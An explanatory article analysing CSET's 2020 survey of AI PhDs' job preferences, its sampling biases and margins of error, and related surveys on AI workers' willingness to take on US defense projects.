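# CSET's 2020 Survey of AI PhDs' Career Preferences

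## Who was surveyed, and how far the sample can be trusted

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020) is a data brief by Catherine Aiken, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University. It reports what 254 people with AI doctorates from leading US universities want from a job. Three-quarters of them would consider working in academia and 68 percent at a large company, but only 31 percent in government.

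CSET opened in January 2019, and the supply of AI specialists was among its first subjects. That September, *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) advised federal agencies to use surveys and focus groups to find out which projects and employment terms would attract AI students and practitioners. Its open research questions included whether AI researchers were receptive to government work, why or why not, and whether anyone had ever contacted them about it. Existing statistics were little help because estimates of the world's AI workforce ranged from about 22,000 researchers with doctorates to more than 700,000 people with machine-learning skills, depending on who counted as an expert. An AI dissertation from a known university is a narrower criterion, but researchers can verify it. Aiken and her co-authors acknowledge that people who meet it are only one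 part of the AI workforce.

### From dissertations to answers

CSET's researchers collected dissertations that contained any of 100 keywords likely to appear in AI or machine-learning work, then removed false matches by hand. They kept only dissertations from 20 universities in the 2018 *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of AI programs, from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford to the University of Wisconsin-Madison. This gave them nearly 3,500 people for the years 2014 to 2018. A keyword search can also include people who used a little machine learning in a thesis and then left the field, but this seems to have been a minor problem, since 84 percent of respondents named machine learning as a field they currently work in.

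The researchers next searched public profiles for email addresses and found 2,325. That count includes some people who graduated before 2014 or in 2019 and whose addresses the team already had, so it does not mean the team had addresses for two-thirds of the 3,500. Those graduates made up less than a fifth of respondents.

Aiken and colleagues sent out the questionnaire in three waves. A pilot in November 2019 went to 150 randomly chosen people, of whom 7 percent replied, and the team dropped two follow-up questions as a result. The main mailing in December had a response rate of 11 percent. In January 2020 the team found new addresses for 109 people whose first ones had failed, and 14 percent of them replied. The team pooled all three waves, which gave 254 completed questionnaires. Each had 40 to 45 questions and took 18 minutes on average. Another 39 people answered only some of the questions.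 The team excluded them after checking that their answers would not have changed the reported results.

Everyone in the sample had finished a doctorate, though some descriptions of the survey get this wrong. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) calls it a survey of PhD students, even though Zwetsloot worked on both. Aiken herself, in a radio interview with Federal News Network, first said "Ph.D. graduates" and then "students" a few sentences later. Most respondents were between one and six years past the degree. Unlike current students, they had already chosen at least one employer, so they could explain a decision they had made.

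### What an 11 percent response rate means

The response rate is the number of completed surveys divided by the number of people invited. CSET used the strictest standard version, which keeps people in the denominator even if their eligibility can't be confirmed. Excluding addresses known to be dead raises the rate to 12 percent. The choice of denominator made more difference for an autumn 2019 survey of AI conference authors, used by both Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and Zwetsloot and colleagues. Both report 524 responses, but the first group divides by 2,652 people and gets a response rate of 20 percent, while the second divides by 3,030 and gets 17 percent.

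CSET's response rate is low by any of these measures, though not unusual for this population. A much larger survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had a response rate of 15 percent. By contrast, more than 90 percent of new doctoral recipients answer the federal Survey of Earned Doctorates, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

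A low rate does not make a result wrong by itself. The error that non-response adds to an average has two parts:

bias = (share who did not answer) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If the people who ignored the email think like the people who answered it, the 11 percent response rate does not bias CSET's figure. If the two groups differ by ten percentage points, the figure is off by about nine. With a 90 percent response rate, the same difference would move it by only one. The response rate therefore determines how much a difference between the groups affects the published figure, but readers can't tell from it whether the groups differ.

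The American Association for Public Opinion Research, which maintains the standard formulas for response rates, similarly reports in *Response Rates* (2022) that some of the least biased results have come from surveys with mediocre response rates. It advises readers to look for other signs of quality, such as agreement with outside findings. For CSET's survey, that means comparing the 254 respondents with what else is known about AI PhDs.

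### Is the sample representative?

Aiken and colleagues describe their respondents as representative "in terms of gender, nationality, and current country of employment," but the evidence is not equally strong for all three. They say in the appendix that the claim is hard to check because no authoritative figures exist on who makes up the AI workforce.

Men were 74 percent of respondents, which CSET considers typical of the field. Among the AI conference authors whom Zhang and colleagues studied, men were 91 percent of respondents and 89 percent of non-respondents. That group was worldwide, so the comparison does not refute CSET's claim, but it shows how much the typical share of men depends on the group used for comparison.

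The survey report compares the 58 percent of respondents who are US citizens with a figure of 55 percent for all US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). But computing is more international than STEM as a whole. In 2017, 62 percent of PhD students in computer science, information science and computer engineering were foreigners without permanent residence, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues. Only 42 percent of CSET's respondents were non-citizens, even counting permanent residents. Some of this gap may arise because the 2017 figure covers enrolled students across the country, while CSET surveyed recent graduates of 20 programs. Still, the sample may well include too many Americans. If so, the 31 percent figure for government is too high, since citizens were more willing than international PhDs to consider government jobs.

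CSET also tested the sample more directly by comparing respondents with its full dataset of AI PhDs. It found that the two were similar in country of undergraduate education, country of employment and year of graduation. This is the right comparison, but CSET did not print the full dataset's figures next to the sample's, so a reader cannot judge how close the match was.

A companion brief by the same three authors, *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, published three months later in September 2020, makes the match look less secure. It acknowledges that Chinese nationals are "somewhat underrepresented". Only 8 percent of respondents were Chinese by birth, while Chinese nationals made up 16 percent of US STEM doctorates. The brief suggests missing email addresses as the cause. Of the people whose addresses CSET could not find, 17 percent worked in China, compared with 1 percent of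 those whose addresses it found. The survey therefore had almost no chance of reaching graduates who had gone to China, which also weakens the claim about country of employment.

Missing addresses are probably only part of the explanation. Of the people whose addresses CSET found, 20 percent had a Chinese undergraduate degree, while only 8 percent of respondents were born in China. Birthplace and place of first degree can differ, but the gap suggests that Chinese-trained graduates who received the email were also less likely to reply.

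The sample's largest known distortion is that it overrepresents academics, which CSET acknowledges from the start. In the sample, 54 percent worked in academia and 38 percent in the private sector. When CSET coded the CVs of graduates of the same kind of program from the same years, it found 34 percent in academia and 60 percent in the private sector. Academics may be more willing to fill in a survey, and their addresses are easier to find because universities post them online.

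Other surveys of AI specialists have also over-represented academics or under-represented people from industry. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that academics were more likely than others to answer their survey, and they call this a common bias in surveys of AI talent. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts on AI risk, people from industry made up 17.2 percent of those approached but 7.9 percent of participants.

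The CV figures may not be directly comparable with the survey's. They come from a December 2019 report for which CSET gathered career data on 2,000 recent AI PhDs. According to its summary, around 60 percent go to companies "after completing their degree." That could mean first jobs, while the survey recorded current ones. The private-sector share in late 2019 may have been somewhat above or below 60 percent, but the sample would be balanced only if the share was far below that.

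The balance between academics and company researchers in the sample matters because the two groups gave different answers. CSET's *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources to Build the Domestic Talent* later analyzed a question put to half of the same respondents. More than 75 percent of academics ranked government research funding among the three most important resources for a country's AI talent pool, compared with 50 percent of private-sector respondents. A strong private sector was in the top three for 46 percent of academics and 71 percent of private-sector respondents. Aiken and colleagues also report that respondents were most likely to consider jobs in the sector where they already worked, so a sample with too many academics will make academia look more popular than it is.

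### How far the numbers could move

Chance alone puts a margin around every percentage in the brief. For the 31 percent who would consider a government job, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 254) ≈ 0.057

or about 5.7 points either way, a range of roughly 25 to 37 percent. Smaller groups have wider margins. A result near 50 percent carries about 8 points either way among the 146 US citizens in the sample and more than 9 among the 108 international PhDs. The formula treats the 254 as a random draw from all AI PhDs. They were not one, so the margin covers bad luck in the draw and leaves out every bias described above.

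The effect of the sector skew is harder to work out, because the brief does not break down willingness to consider each kind of job by current employer. The rates in the table are therefore assumptions, chosen to reproduce the published totals and give people a preference for their own sector. The last column applies these rates to a population with the CV-based shares of 34 percent academics, 60 percent private-sector staff and 6 percent others.

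| Would consider a job in | Academics (assumed) | Private-sector staff (assumed) | Others (assumed) | Published total | Reweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 95% | 50% | 59% | 75% | about 66% |
| A large company | 53% | 90% | 65% | 68% | about 76% |
| Government | 35% | 25% | 33% | 31% | about 29% |

The reweighted figure for academia is 0.34 × 95 + 0.60 × 50 + 0.06 × 59, or 65.8 percent. The correction moves about a fifth of the sample from academia to the private sector, so each total shifts by roughly a fifth of the difference between those two groups. The assumed difference is 45 points for academic jobs, so that total drops by nine points, and ten points for government jobs, so that total drops by two.

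Under these assumptions, large companies overtake academia and lead by ten points. Weaker preferences would also erase academia's lead. If people outside both sectors are indifferent between the two kinds of job, the lead disappears once academics favor academia by about 22 points and private-sector staff favor large companies by about 12. Preferences of that size would be unsurprising, so the published ranking of academia above large companies is fragile.

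The gap between academia and government is much less sensitive to reweighting. Reweighting could raise interest in government from the published 31 percent to about 49 percent at most, and only if private-sector staff were the only people interested in it. It could not lower interest in academia from the published 75 percent to below about 60 percent.

These corrections assume that the private-sector staff who answered resemble those who did not, and reweighting by sector cannot test that assumption. Government's low standing is robust, but its exact rank is uncertain. Non-profit organizations were only three points higher, at 34 percent, and a gap that small could easily be chance in a sample of 254.

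## What AI PhDs said about jobs and employers

Aiken and colleagues asked about jobs in four ways, and the resulting percentages are not interchangeable. Respondents rated how important nine factors would be in making a future job attractive, and they could rate every factor extremely important. For their first job after the doctorate, they could pick no more than five considerations that had mattered most. They also said how likely they were to consider a job in each sector, and they scored a typical job in each of two sectors on each factor.

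### What makes a job attractive

Respondents rated four factors highest: growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. Between 64 and 70 percent called each of these extremely important, and the differences are too small to rank the four. Location and salary came next. Social impact, family considerations, and access to computing power and data were rated lowest, though most respondents considered even these at least somewhat important.

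The tiers come from average scores, with 3 points for "extremely important", 2 for "somewhat" and 1 for "not at all". The average therefore depends on both ends of the scale:

average = 2 + (share answering "extremely") − (share answering "not at all")

About half of respondents rated social impact extremely important, roughly the same share as for location and salary, but its average rating was lower. Unless those shares differed considerably, more respondents must have rated social impact not at all important than gave that rating to location or salary. AI PhDs seem to have been more divided over social impact than over salary.

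Ratings of this kind also overstate the importance of everything on the list. NCSES, the US government's statistics center for science and engineering, describes an analysis that sorted doctorate holders into five types by how important they considered various job factors. One type rated everything very important, and another rated everything somewhat important. These people raise or lower all the scores together, and their answers don't show which factors they would give up to get others.

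Respondents gave salary middling importance in late 2019, when they were probably weighing smaller differences in pay between employers than new PhDs were in 2025. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that hedge funds, where a new PhD's total pay can exceed $1 million, had until then offered one of the most lucrative paths.

The low rank of computing power is more surprising, because many people in the field believe that researchers leave universities for companies to get more of it. CSET's 2022 report *AI Faculty Shortages* cites the survey as evidence against that belief and adds that respondents did not see universities as much worse than industry for access to computing power. It says this may be true only of elite universities, which often have their own supercomputers. Musser and Dunham later surveyed more than 500 AI researchers for *Resource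 Democratization* and found more concern about shortages of talent and data than about computing power.

### Why location counted for more in real decisions

Sixty-three percent of respondents picked location as a reason for where they went after the doctorate, putting it alongside the four leading factors, each picked by at least half. When respondents considered future jobs, location ranked below all four.

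The two sets of percentages are on different scales. In the question about their first job, respondents could pick up to five of ten factors, the same nine plus immigration concerns, so the average factor could not score above 50 percent. The ratings had no such ceiling. Location's 63 percent is therefore a high score, and its standing relative to the other factors rose.

Aiken and colleagues infer that location may not be a main source of a job's appeal but still matters when people choose a job. A plausible reason is that people can imagine an attractive job being somewhere convenient, but accepting an actual offer means moving to where the job is, perhaps with a partner who also needs work. People may therefore rule out some offers because of location, then choose among the rest based on research and colleagues.

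Social impact, by contrast, mattered less in respondents' past decisions than in their ideal jobs. That fits the same explanation, but their priorities may also have changed since graduation, or they may have remembered their reasons selectively. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Location also matters to PhDs outside AI. Kuo (2016), reporting in *Science* on a survey of 3,669 PhD recipients in science, engineering and the social sciences, lists it among the top considerations in choosing a job. AI PhDs who picked location may have had professional or personal reasons, such as being near other employers or near family. When Zwetsloot and colleagues asked AI conference authors what would influence a move to another country, 91 percent chose professional opportunities, and majorities also chose lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relations.

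### Which employers they would consider

Seventy-five percent of respondents said they were somewhat or extremely likely to consider a job in academia, compared with 68 percent for large companies, 44 percent for small companies, 34 percent for non-profits and 31 percent for government. Respondents answered for each sector separately and were open to about two and a half of the five on average, so the 31 percent for government includes people who would rather work elsewhere.

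According to CSET, respondents also answered "extremely likely" significantly more often for academia than for companies of either size. This is partly because academics were overrepresented in the sample.

How a job is described may matter as much as who the employer is. In 2020 the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories, polled 398 PhD students specializing in AI. CSET reports that 90 percent were interested in industry research and 71 percent in research-oriented academic careers. About 65 percent were interested in research at government labs and agencies, roughly double the share of CSET's respondents who would consider government.

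The association polled students, while CSET polled graduates. The wording also differed, and being "interested" in a job is a weaker commitment than being likely to consider one. Finally, the association asked specifically about research. This probably explains a good part of the gap, since the students found non-research careers much less attractive in every sector. CSET didn't specify what a government job would involve, so many of its respondents may have pictured one without research.

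The brief's summary is also misleading about academia. It says that "after PhD completion, 80 percent of respondents planned on entering" US academia and 60 percent the US private sector, and CSET repeats this on its website. The survey question was about which career tracks had interested people most when they started the doctorate, and they could choose up to three. In the companion brief on immigration, Aiken and colleagues report that 32 percent had planned on US academia but not the private sector, 12 percent on the private sector but not academia, and 48 percent on both. The 80 and 60 percent figures both include the 48 percent who chose both tracks.

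Plans at the start of a doctorate also do not reliably predict plans at its end. *The declining interest in an academic career* (Roach and Sauermann, 2017) followed 854 science and engineering students at 39 US universities from early in their doctorates in 2010 to near the end in 2013. At the start, 80 percent found an academic research career attractive. Three years later, 55 percent of all students still did, 25 percent had lost interest and 5 percent had gained it.

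Interest was steadier among the 87 computer scientists in that study. It also began at 80 percent, and it ended at about 73 percent, with 65 percent remaining interested and 8 percent becoming interested. That is close to CSET's 75 percent, but Roach and Sauermann told students to set job availability aside, while CSET's respondents could consider their chances of getting a job.

Political events can change such answers much faster. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026) describes a survey from March 2025, soon after the new US administration had disrupted research funding. A third of those who had previously thought they were likely to have an academic career no longer thought so. AAU, an association of US research universities, notes that the share satisfied with or neutral about having pursued a PhD fell from 92 to 76 percent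 in six months. CSET's sector figures may be just as out of date, but nobody has repeated the survey to check.

### How they rated a typical job in each sector

To learn what lay behind these preferences, the researchers had each person score typical jobs in two randomly chosen sectors, from 1 for extremely unattractive to 5 for extremely attractive. An endnote in the brief says there were six sectors, but it lists only five groups:

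102 (academia) + 101 (government) + 103 (non-profit) + 101 (large company) + 101 (small company) = 508 = 2 × 254

That is exactly two ratings for each respondent, which leaves none for a sixth sector. The error may come from the question about likelihood, which listed founding a small company separately from working for one.

About 100 of the 254 respondents therefore rated each sector. Five sectors make ten possible pairs, so only about 25 people would have rated any given pair, such as government and academia. Most comparisons between sectors therefore compare ratings from different people. If individual scores vary by about one point around the average, which is common on a five-point scale, the difference between two sectors has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points, so small gaps could easily be due to chance.

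The survey randomly assigned the sectors each person judged, but Aiken and colleagues still found a slight correlation between a person's current sector and the scores they gave.

| Sector | Would consider a job there | Strong points of a typical job | Weak points of a typical job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 75% | Colleagues, technical challenges, research freedom | Salary |
| Large company | 68% | Salary, computing and data | None reported |
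| Small company | 44% | Growth opportunities | Computing and data, where it trails government |
| Non-profit | 34% | Social impact, colleagues | Salary, the lowest of the five |
| Government | 31% | Social impact | Growth, colleagues and research freedom, all the lowest of the five; salary |

AI PhDs rated academia highest on average across all factors, with large companies a close second. Government came last on three of the four things they valued most: growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, and freedom to pursue research interests. On the fourth, technical challenges, it trailed academia and large companies. They also found government pay unattractive, though better than pay at non-profits.

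Government did relatively well on factors that mattered less to respondents. They found its jobs somewhat attractive for their social impact. They rated its computing and data resources above those of small companies and non-profits, but below those of academia and large companies. Zwetsloot therefore slightly overstated the result when he told Federal News Network that respondents had a positive impression of government's resources.

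Nearly all these opinions came from people who worked outside government. Academia and the private sector employed 92 percent of respondents, leaving about 20 in non-profits, government and everything else, and only one person had a second job in the public sector. The scores therefore measure government's reputation among AI PhDs, and that reputation may be wrong. Zwetsloot said in the same interview that it is often wrong about colleagues, though the survey contains no evidence on this.

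### Who had heard from a recruiter

Most respondents had heard from a recruiter or someone similar about a job at a company, in academia or both. Fewer than one in five had heard from anyone about a government job, and the same was true of non-profit jobs. Zwetsloot put the government figure at 19 percent, or about 48 people.

The sectors that approached the most AI PhDs were also the ones the most PhDs would consider working in. This correlation does not show that government would become more popular if it recruited harder. Large companies have many openings and pay well, which could explain both their recruiting and their appeal. Government agencies may also make little effort to recruit because they expect to be turned down. Aiken and colleagues mention a shortage of jobs and doubts about whether recruiting works as possible reasons for government's low figures, and they call the effect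 of more recruiting unclear.

The comparison is also between five sectors rather than individuals. Aiken and her co-authors do not report whether the 19 percent whom government had approached were more willing to work there than everyone else. Even if they were, recruiters might have picked people who already looked interested. To measure the effect of being approached, an agency would have to contact a random selection of graduates and compare their later interest with that of the rest.

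Some respondents would consider working in government without having been approached. Even if all of the 19 percent who had been approached were among the 31 percent who would consider it, that leaves 12 percent of the sample, or about 30 people.

### US citizens and international PhDs

The 146 US citizens and 108 international PhDs rated most job factors similarly, with no significant differences on growth, research freedom, technical challenges or salary. Citizens were more likely to call colleagues, location, social impact and family extremely important.

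Location divided them sharply. In the companion brief, Aiken and colleagues report that 54 percent of the 211 respondents working in the United States called it extremely important, including 64 percent of the 135 citizens among them. For the other 76 people, that implies

(0.54 × 211 − 0.64 × 135) / 76 ≈ 0.36

or about 36 percent, close to the 33 percent among respondents working abroad. People who had already moved to another country for a doctorate may simply have been less attached to a particular place.

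International PhDs working in the United States and citizens differed more in their reasons for choosing their first job after the doctorate. Salary was a reason for 61 percent of the international PhDs and 41 percent of citizens. Immigration concerns mattered to 44 percent of the international PhDs and to no citizens. Citizens more often picked closeness to family and friends (43 percent, compared with 12 percent) and social impact (42 percent of citizens).

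The brief's summary describes salary as a more frequent consideration for international PhDs, but this is true only for that past decision. Respondents could pick at most five considerations, which may explain part of the difference. Someone whose family lives on another continent is unlikely to pick living near them, which leaves a pick available for salary.

The 12 percent figure for family probably understates how much international PhDs as a whole care about family, because it covers only those who stayed in the United States. Those who most wanted to be near relatives abroad had often left. Of the 43 respondents working outside the United States, half gave family-related reasons for leaving when Aiken and colleagues asked them to explain in their own words.

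The groups also differed in the employers they would consider. International PhDs were more inclined to start a small company, while citizens were more willing to work for one or for government. Speaking to Federal News Network, Aiken put the share of citizens who would consider government at about 37 percent. She gave no figure for international PhDs, but the totals imply one:

(0.31 × 254 − 0.37 × 146) / 108 ≈ 0.23

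About 23 percent of international PhDs would consider a government job. Aiken's 37 percent may refer only to the 135 citizens who work in the United States, since she had just been talking about them. If so, the figure for everyone else is about 24 percent.

Aiken linked citizens' greater interest in government to their interest in social impact. Eligibility rules could explain it equally well. Many federal jobs are open only to citizens, so some international PhDs may have said they were unlikely to consider government because they doubted it could hire them. The 14-point gap between the groups is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Citizens were very probably more willing to consider government, but the survey was too small to measure the gap precisely.

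## Willingness to do defense work: evidence from separate surveys

The June 2020 brief reports no question about defense, and "government" in it could mean anything from a civilian science agency to the armed forces. The 31 percent who would consider a government job therefore does not measure the share willing to work for the Department of Defense (DOD). The share willing to do military work could be lower, because some people who would join a civilian agency object to the military. It could be higher, because DOD funds AI projects at companies and universities, so people can do military research without taking a government job.

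Five months later, CSET published *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a survey of how AI staff in industry felt about working on such projects.

### CSET's survey of AI industry staff

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a DOD program to develop computer vision that detects and classifies objects. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, and the press wrote of a rift between Silicon Valley and the military. Aiken, Kagan and Page wanted to know whether the protesters were typical.

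The researchers used LinkedIn to find people who listed AI skills such as machine learning or computer vision and who worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 of these people and received 160 responses (4 percent), including partly completed questionnaires. Most respondents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, and 60 percent named engineering as a main activity. The respondents were a broader group than the AI PhDs in the June brief, and none worked mainly in academia.

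Of the 140 people who said how they felt about working on a DOD-funded AI project, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and just under a quarter were negative. In an article on the survey, CSET reports that 7 percent felt extremely negative, but only 90 people saw the version of the question that offered this answer, so the figure represents about six people.

People's views of the military may have affected whether they replied. To check, the team tried an invitation that did not mention defense or security, and the response rate hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring because each pilot round went to 300 people. A response rate of 3 or 4 percent would yield about ten replies, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. Seven percent of all the people contacted opted out, more than the share who responded.

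Only 67 respondents rated individual government agencies, but the differences in their ratings are another reason not to treat "government" as a single employer. Most felt favorable toward the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and DARPA, DOD's own advanced research agency. Respondents rated the Department of Homeland Security lowest, and their ratings of the National Security Agency were slightly unfavorable on balance.

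People who had worked for an organization with DOD funding were more positive, especially if they had worked on the funded project. CSET suggests that DOD's efforts to build relationships with technology companies may be part of the reason. Self-selection would produce the same pattern, since people who object to military work can avoid employers and projects that involve it. Aiken, Kagan and Page also checked federal contract records and found that 63 percent of respondents worked at a company that had held a DOD contract since 2015. These respondents' views did not differ from those of the others, probably because many had not worked on the contracts or did not know about them.

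### Reasons for and against

Respondents named the most convincing reasons for and against defense work twice, first in their own words and then from a list. In their own words, about 65 percent cited doing good, most often for the country, as a reason to take part, and 40 percent cited research and funding opportunities. From the list, the top reason to take part was interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources.

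Aiken told Axios in *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) that the biggest draw was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems." That matches the answers respondents chose from a list better than the ones they wrote themselves. The list may have favored research because it left out some of the ways of doing good that respondents had described, such as advancing science. Or people may think of doing good first, but find the research benefits more compelling when reminded of them.

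The two methods gave more similar results for the reasons against DOD work. When respondents answered in their own words, 59 percent wrote about causing harm, and the most common choice from the list was discomfort with how DOD might use the work. Research restrictions came next, including paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing. These practical problems mattered more to people who were positive about DOD projects. Only one of the 17 people with negative views who answered chose clearance requirements as a drawback.

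Supporters and opponents also differed in what would make them more willing to do defense work. Forty percent of those with positive views chose a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9 percent of those with negative views. Opponents more often chose administrative or other non-combat work. Both groups chose the ability to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, more than anything else.

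A majority of all respondents said they would be more willing if the money were only for basic research, which seeks general knowledge, rather than applied research, which aims at a particular use. Respondents to a pilot version were also more positive about accepting DOD grants for basic research than for applied research, though only 42 people answered. Respondents may prefer basic research because it is further from any weapon, or because it may leave them freer to choose their problems and publish their results, which AI PhDs in the June brief valued highly. The survey cannot separate these two reasons. Some critics reject the moral distinction between basic and applied research. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) describes military funding of AI research as "enlistment."

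### The experiment

To test how much a project's purpose matters, the team asked respondents to imagine that their employer was considering a bid for a DOD contract, and randomly assigned each respondent one of five project descriptions. Two described humanitarian projects that used machine learning to help predict extreme weather, one for disaster relief in the United States and one for global relief with US allies. Two described battlefield projects that used augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, again with a US and a global version. The fifth described a project that applied machine learning to DOD's back-office operations.

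Eighty-six percent of those who read about the US humanitarian project were willing to work on it, as were 81 percent for the global humanitarian project and 42 percent for the US battlefield project. The groups were small, so these percentages stand for 18 of 21 people, 21 of 26 and 8 of 19. Across all 118 people the figure was 64 percent, which implies a combined rate for the back-office and global battlefield projects:

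(0.64 × 118 − 18 − 21 − 8) / (25 + 27) ≈ 0.55

On the survey's willingness scale, the average for humanitarian projects was 0.9 points higher than for battlefield projects and 0.6 points higher than for back-office work. Both differences were statistically significant. Whether a project was for the United States alone or for global purposes made no significant difference.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the humanitarian groups contained more people sympathetic to the military by chance. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The gap between the two US projects was 44 points, but given the margin of error, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 70 points.

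The descriptions also differed in more than their purpose. Forecasting storms and building headsets are different technical problems, and some respondents may have found one more interesting. Back-office work hurts nobody directly, so its low score suggests that people wanted a project to do some visible good or at least not to be dull. A headset for soldiers is a mild example of battlefield AI, so the 42 percent figure is weak evidence of how many would help build a weapon that selects its own targets.

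When asked how they would react to their employer's bid, 36 percent of respondents said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. Resigning, protesting in public and speaking out publicly were the least common choices.

### Where other surveys find stronger opposition

Two other surveys asked about more dangerous uses. RAND reported the first in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The second was an autumn 2019 survey of AI conference authors. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported its answers about military AI in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

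| Survey | Who answered | Responses | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken, Kagan and Page | AI-skilled staff at US companies | 160 (4%) | Their own willingness to work on DOD projects |
| RAND | Software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defense contractors, and alumni of top computer science departments | 1,178 (1.1%) | Their comfort with military uses of AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two leading AI conferences, worldwide | 524 (17%) | Whether other researchers should do military work |

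RAND's larger sample reduces chance error to about three points, but it does not correct for non-response. The response rate was 1.1 percent, which means that roughly 107,000 people received an invitation. The study's sponsor also had a stake in the results. *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, the U.S. Department of Defense (DOD) request for permission to run the survey, names DOD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Office of Net Assessment as the funders. Their sponsorship may have discouraged some critics of DOD from answering, though it does not make the results wrong.

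RAND's scenarios differed in how close the AI was to the fighting, how much damage it would do and how closely people supervised it. About one-third of respondents at three large technology companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to RAND's key findings, which an Argentine defense university reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. But 71 percent of all respondents were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's later comparison of the two surveys. The full pool also included employees of defense contractors, almost 20 percent of whom had served in the military, compared with less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents.

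Pacifism does not explain this discomfort. Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, reports that nearly 90 percent of RAND's respondents considered military force justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. They were also overwhelmingly comfortable with protective and non-battlefield uses, including helping in natural disasters and intercepting unmanned weapons.

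The conference authors made similar distinctions but were warier overall. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics. If their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to. Resignation was among the rarest answers in CSET's experiment, but respondents there were considering weather forecasts, office software and headsets.

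Of the researchers surveyed, 59 percent supported Google's decision to withdraw from Project Maven and only 9 percent opposed it. These researchers may be a better guide to AI PhDs than CSET's industry sample, because all of them had published AI research. If so, AI PhDs may be less open to military work than the industry survey suggests. The comparison is loose, though, since the researchers came from many countries and were judging what other people should do.

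### Stated willingness and actual choices

CSET's survey measured stated willingness, although CSET argues that it measured "behavior" while RAND measured attitudes. It asked people how willing they would be to work on a hypothetical contract, and nobody had to accept or turn down a project. Stated willingness is still closer to a decision than comfort is, because someone may be comfortable with a technology and have no wish to build it.

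The same comparison lists 164 responses and a 1.4 percent response rate for the CSET survey, while the original report lists 160 responses and a 4 percent rate. A 1.4 percent rate would imply nearly 12,000 invitations, about three times the original number. The comparison also dates the survey to 2019, when the team held its focus groups but had not yet sent the questionnaire. CSET does not explain the different figures, and the original ones are preferable because the original report describes each mailing.

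*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behavior by asking computer science students in Canada and the United States where they had applied for jobs. Among 90 final-year students and recent graduates, 48 percent had no concern about the military using their labor, while 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. Respondents guessed that only 17 percent of people in their field shared these concerns, so students who object may feel more isolated than they are.

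About two-thirds of respondents had applied to at least one of five large technology companies, some of which have well-known military contracts. Of the respondents told that an application conflicted with their stated concerns, only 55 percent said they were less likely to apply. That figure covers concerns about privacy, working conditions, the environment and mental health as well as military use. Respondents worried about military use often said their decision depended on what their own team would be doing.

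Money and the job market explain part of the gap between respondents' concerns and their job applications. Respondents ranked pay first among six listed considerations and ethics last, and several wrote that they could not be selective. A guest on Marketplace described a student who did not want a military technology job but had no other offers. AI PhDs usually have more choice, so their decisions may follow their principles more closely. The student survey cannot show whether they do, because it was small, two-thirds Canadian and not limited to AI.

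Employees' actions in 2026 provide another kind of evidence. That February, the AI company Anthropic was refusing to let DOD use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged those companies to refuse as well. More than 100 Google workers sent a separate letter to one of the company's executives, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

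Signing such a letter is real behavior and can carry a professional risk. But open letters do not measure how common a view is, because a missing signature could mean that someone disagrees, doesn't care or is afraid to sign.

The same problem affects a more striking number from that spring. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bid for union recognition at Google's AI laboratory after the company made a deal with the Pentagon. Computer Weekly reports that 98 percent backed the move, but only members of the Communication Workers Union voted. People who had already joined a union were likely to want it recognized, whatever their colleagues thought about military contracts.

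## What the results mean for government hiring and immigration policy

When Aiken and Zwetsloot discussed their findings on Federal News Network in June 2020, the host summed up the image of government work as lousy jobs, lousy people and lousy pay. The two researchers were less pessimistic. Aiken suggested that agencies advertise the social impact of their work. Zwetsloot wanted agencies to bring their own data scientists to recruiting events so that candidates, who had a low opinion of government colleagues, could meet some of them. He added that many agencies did not yet know whether they needed someone with an AI doctorate or someone with a few years of industry experience. He also thought the roughly 30 percent who would consider a government job were "plenty probably to fill a lot of government needs" for PhDs.

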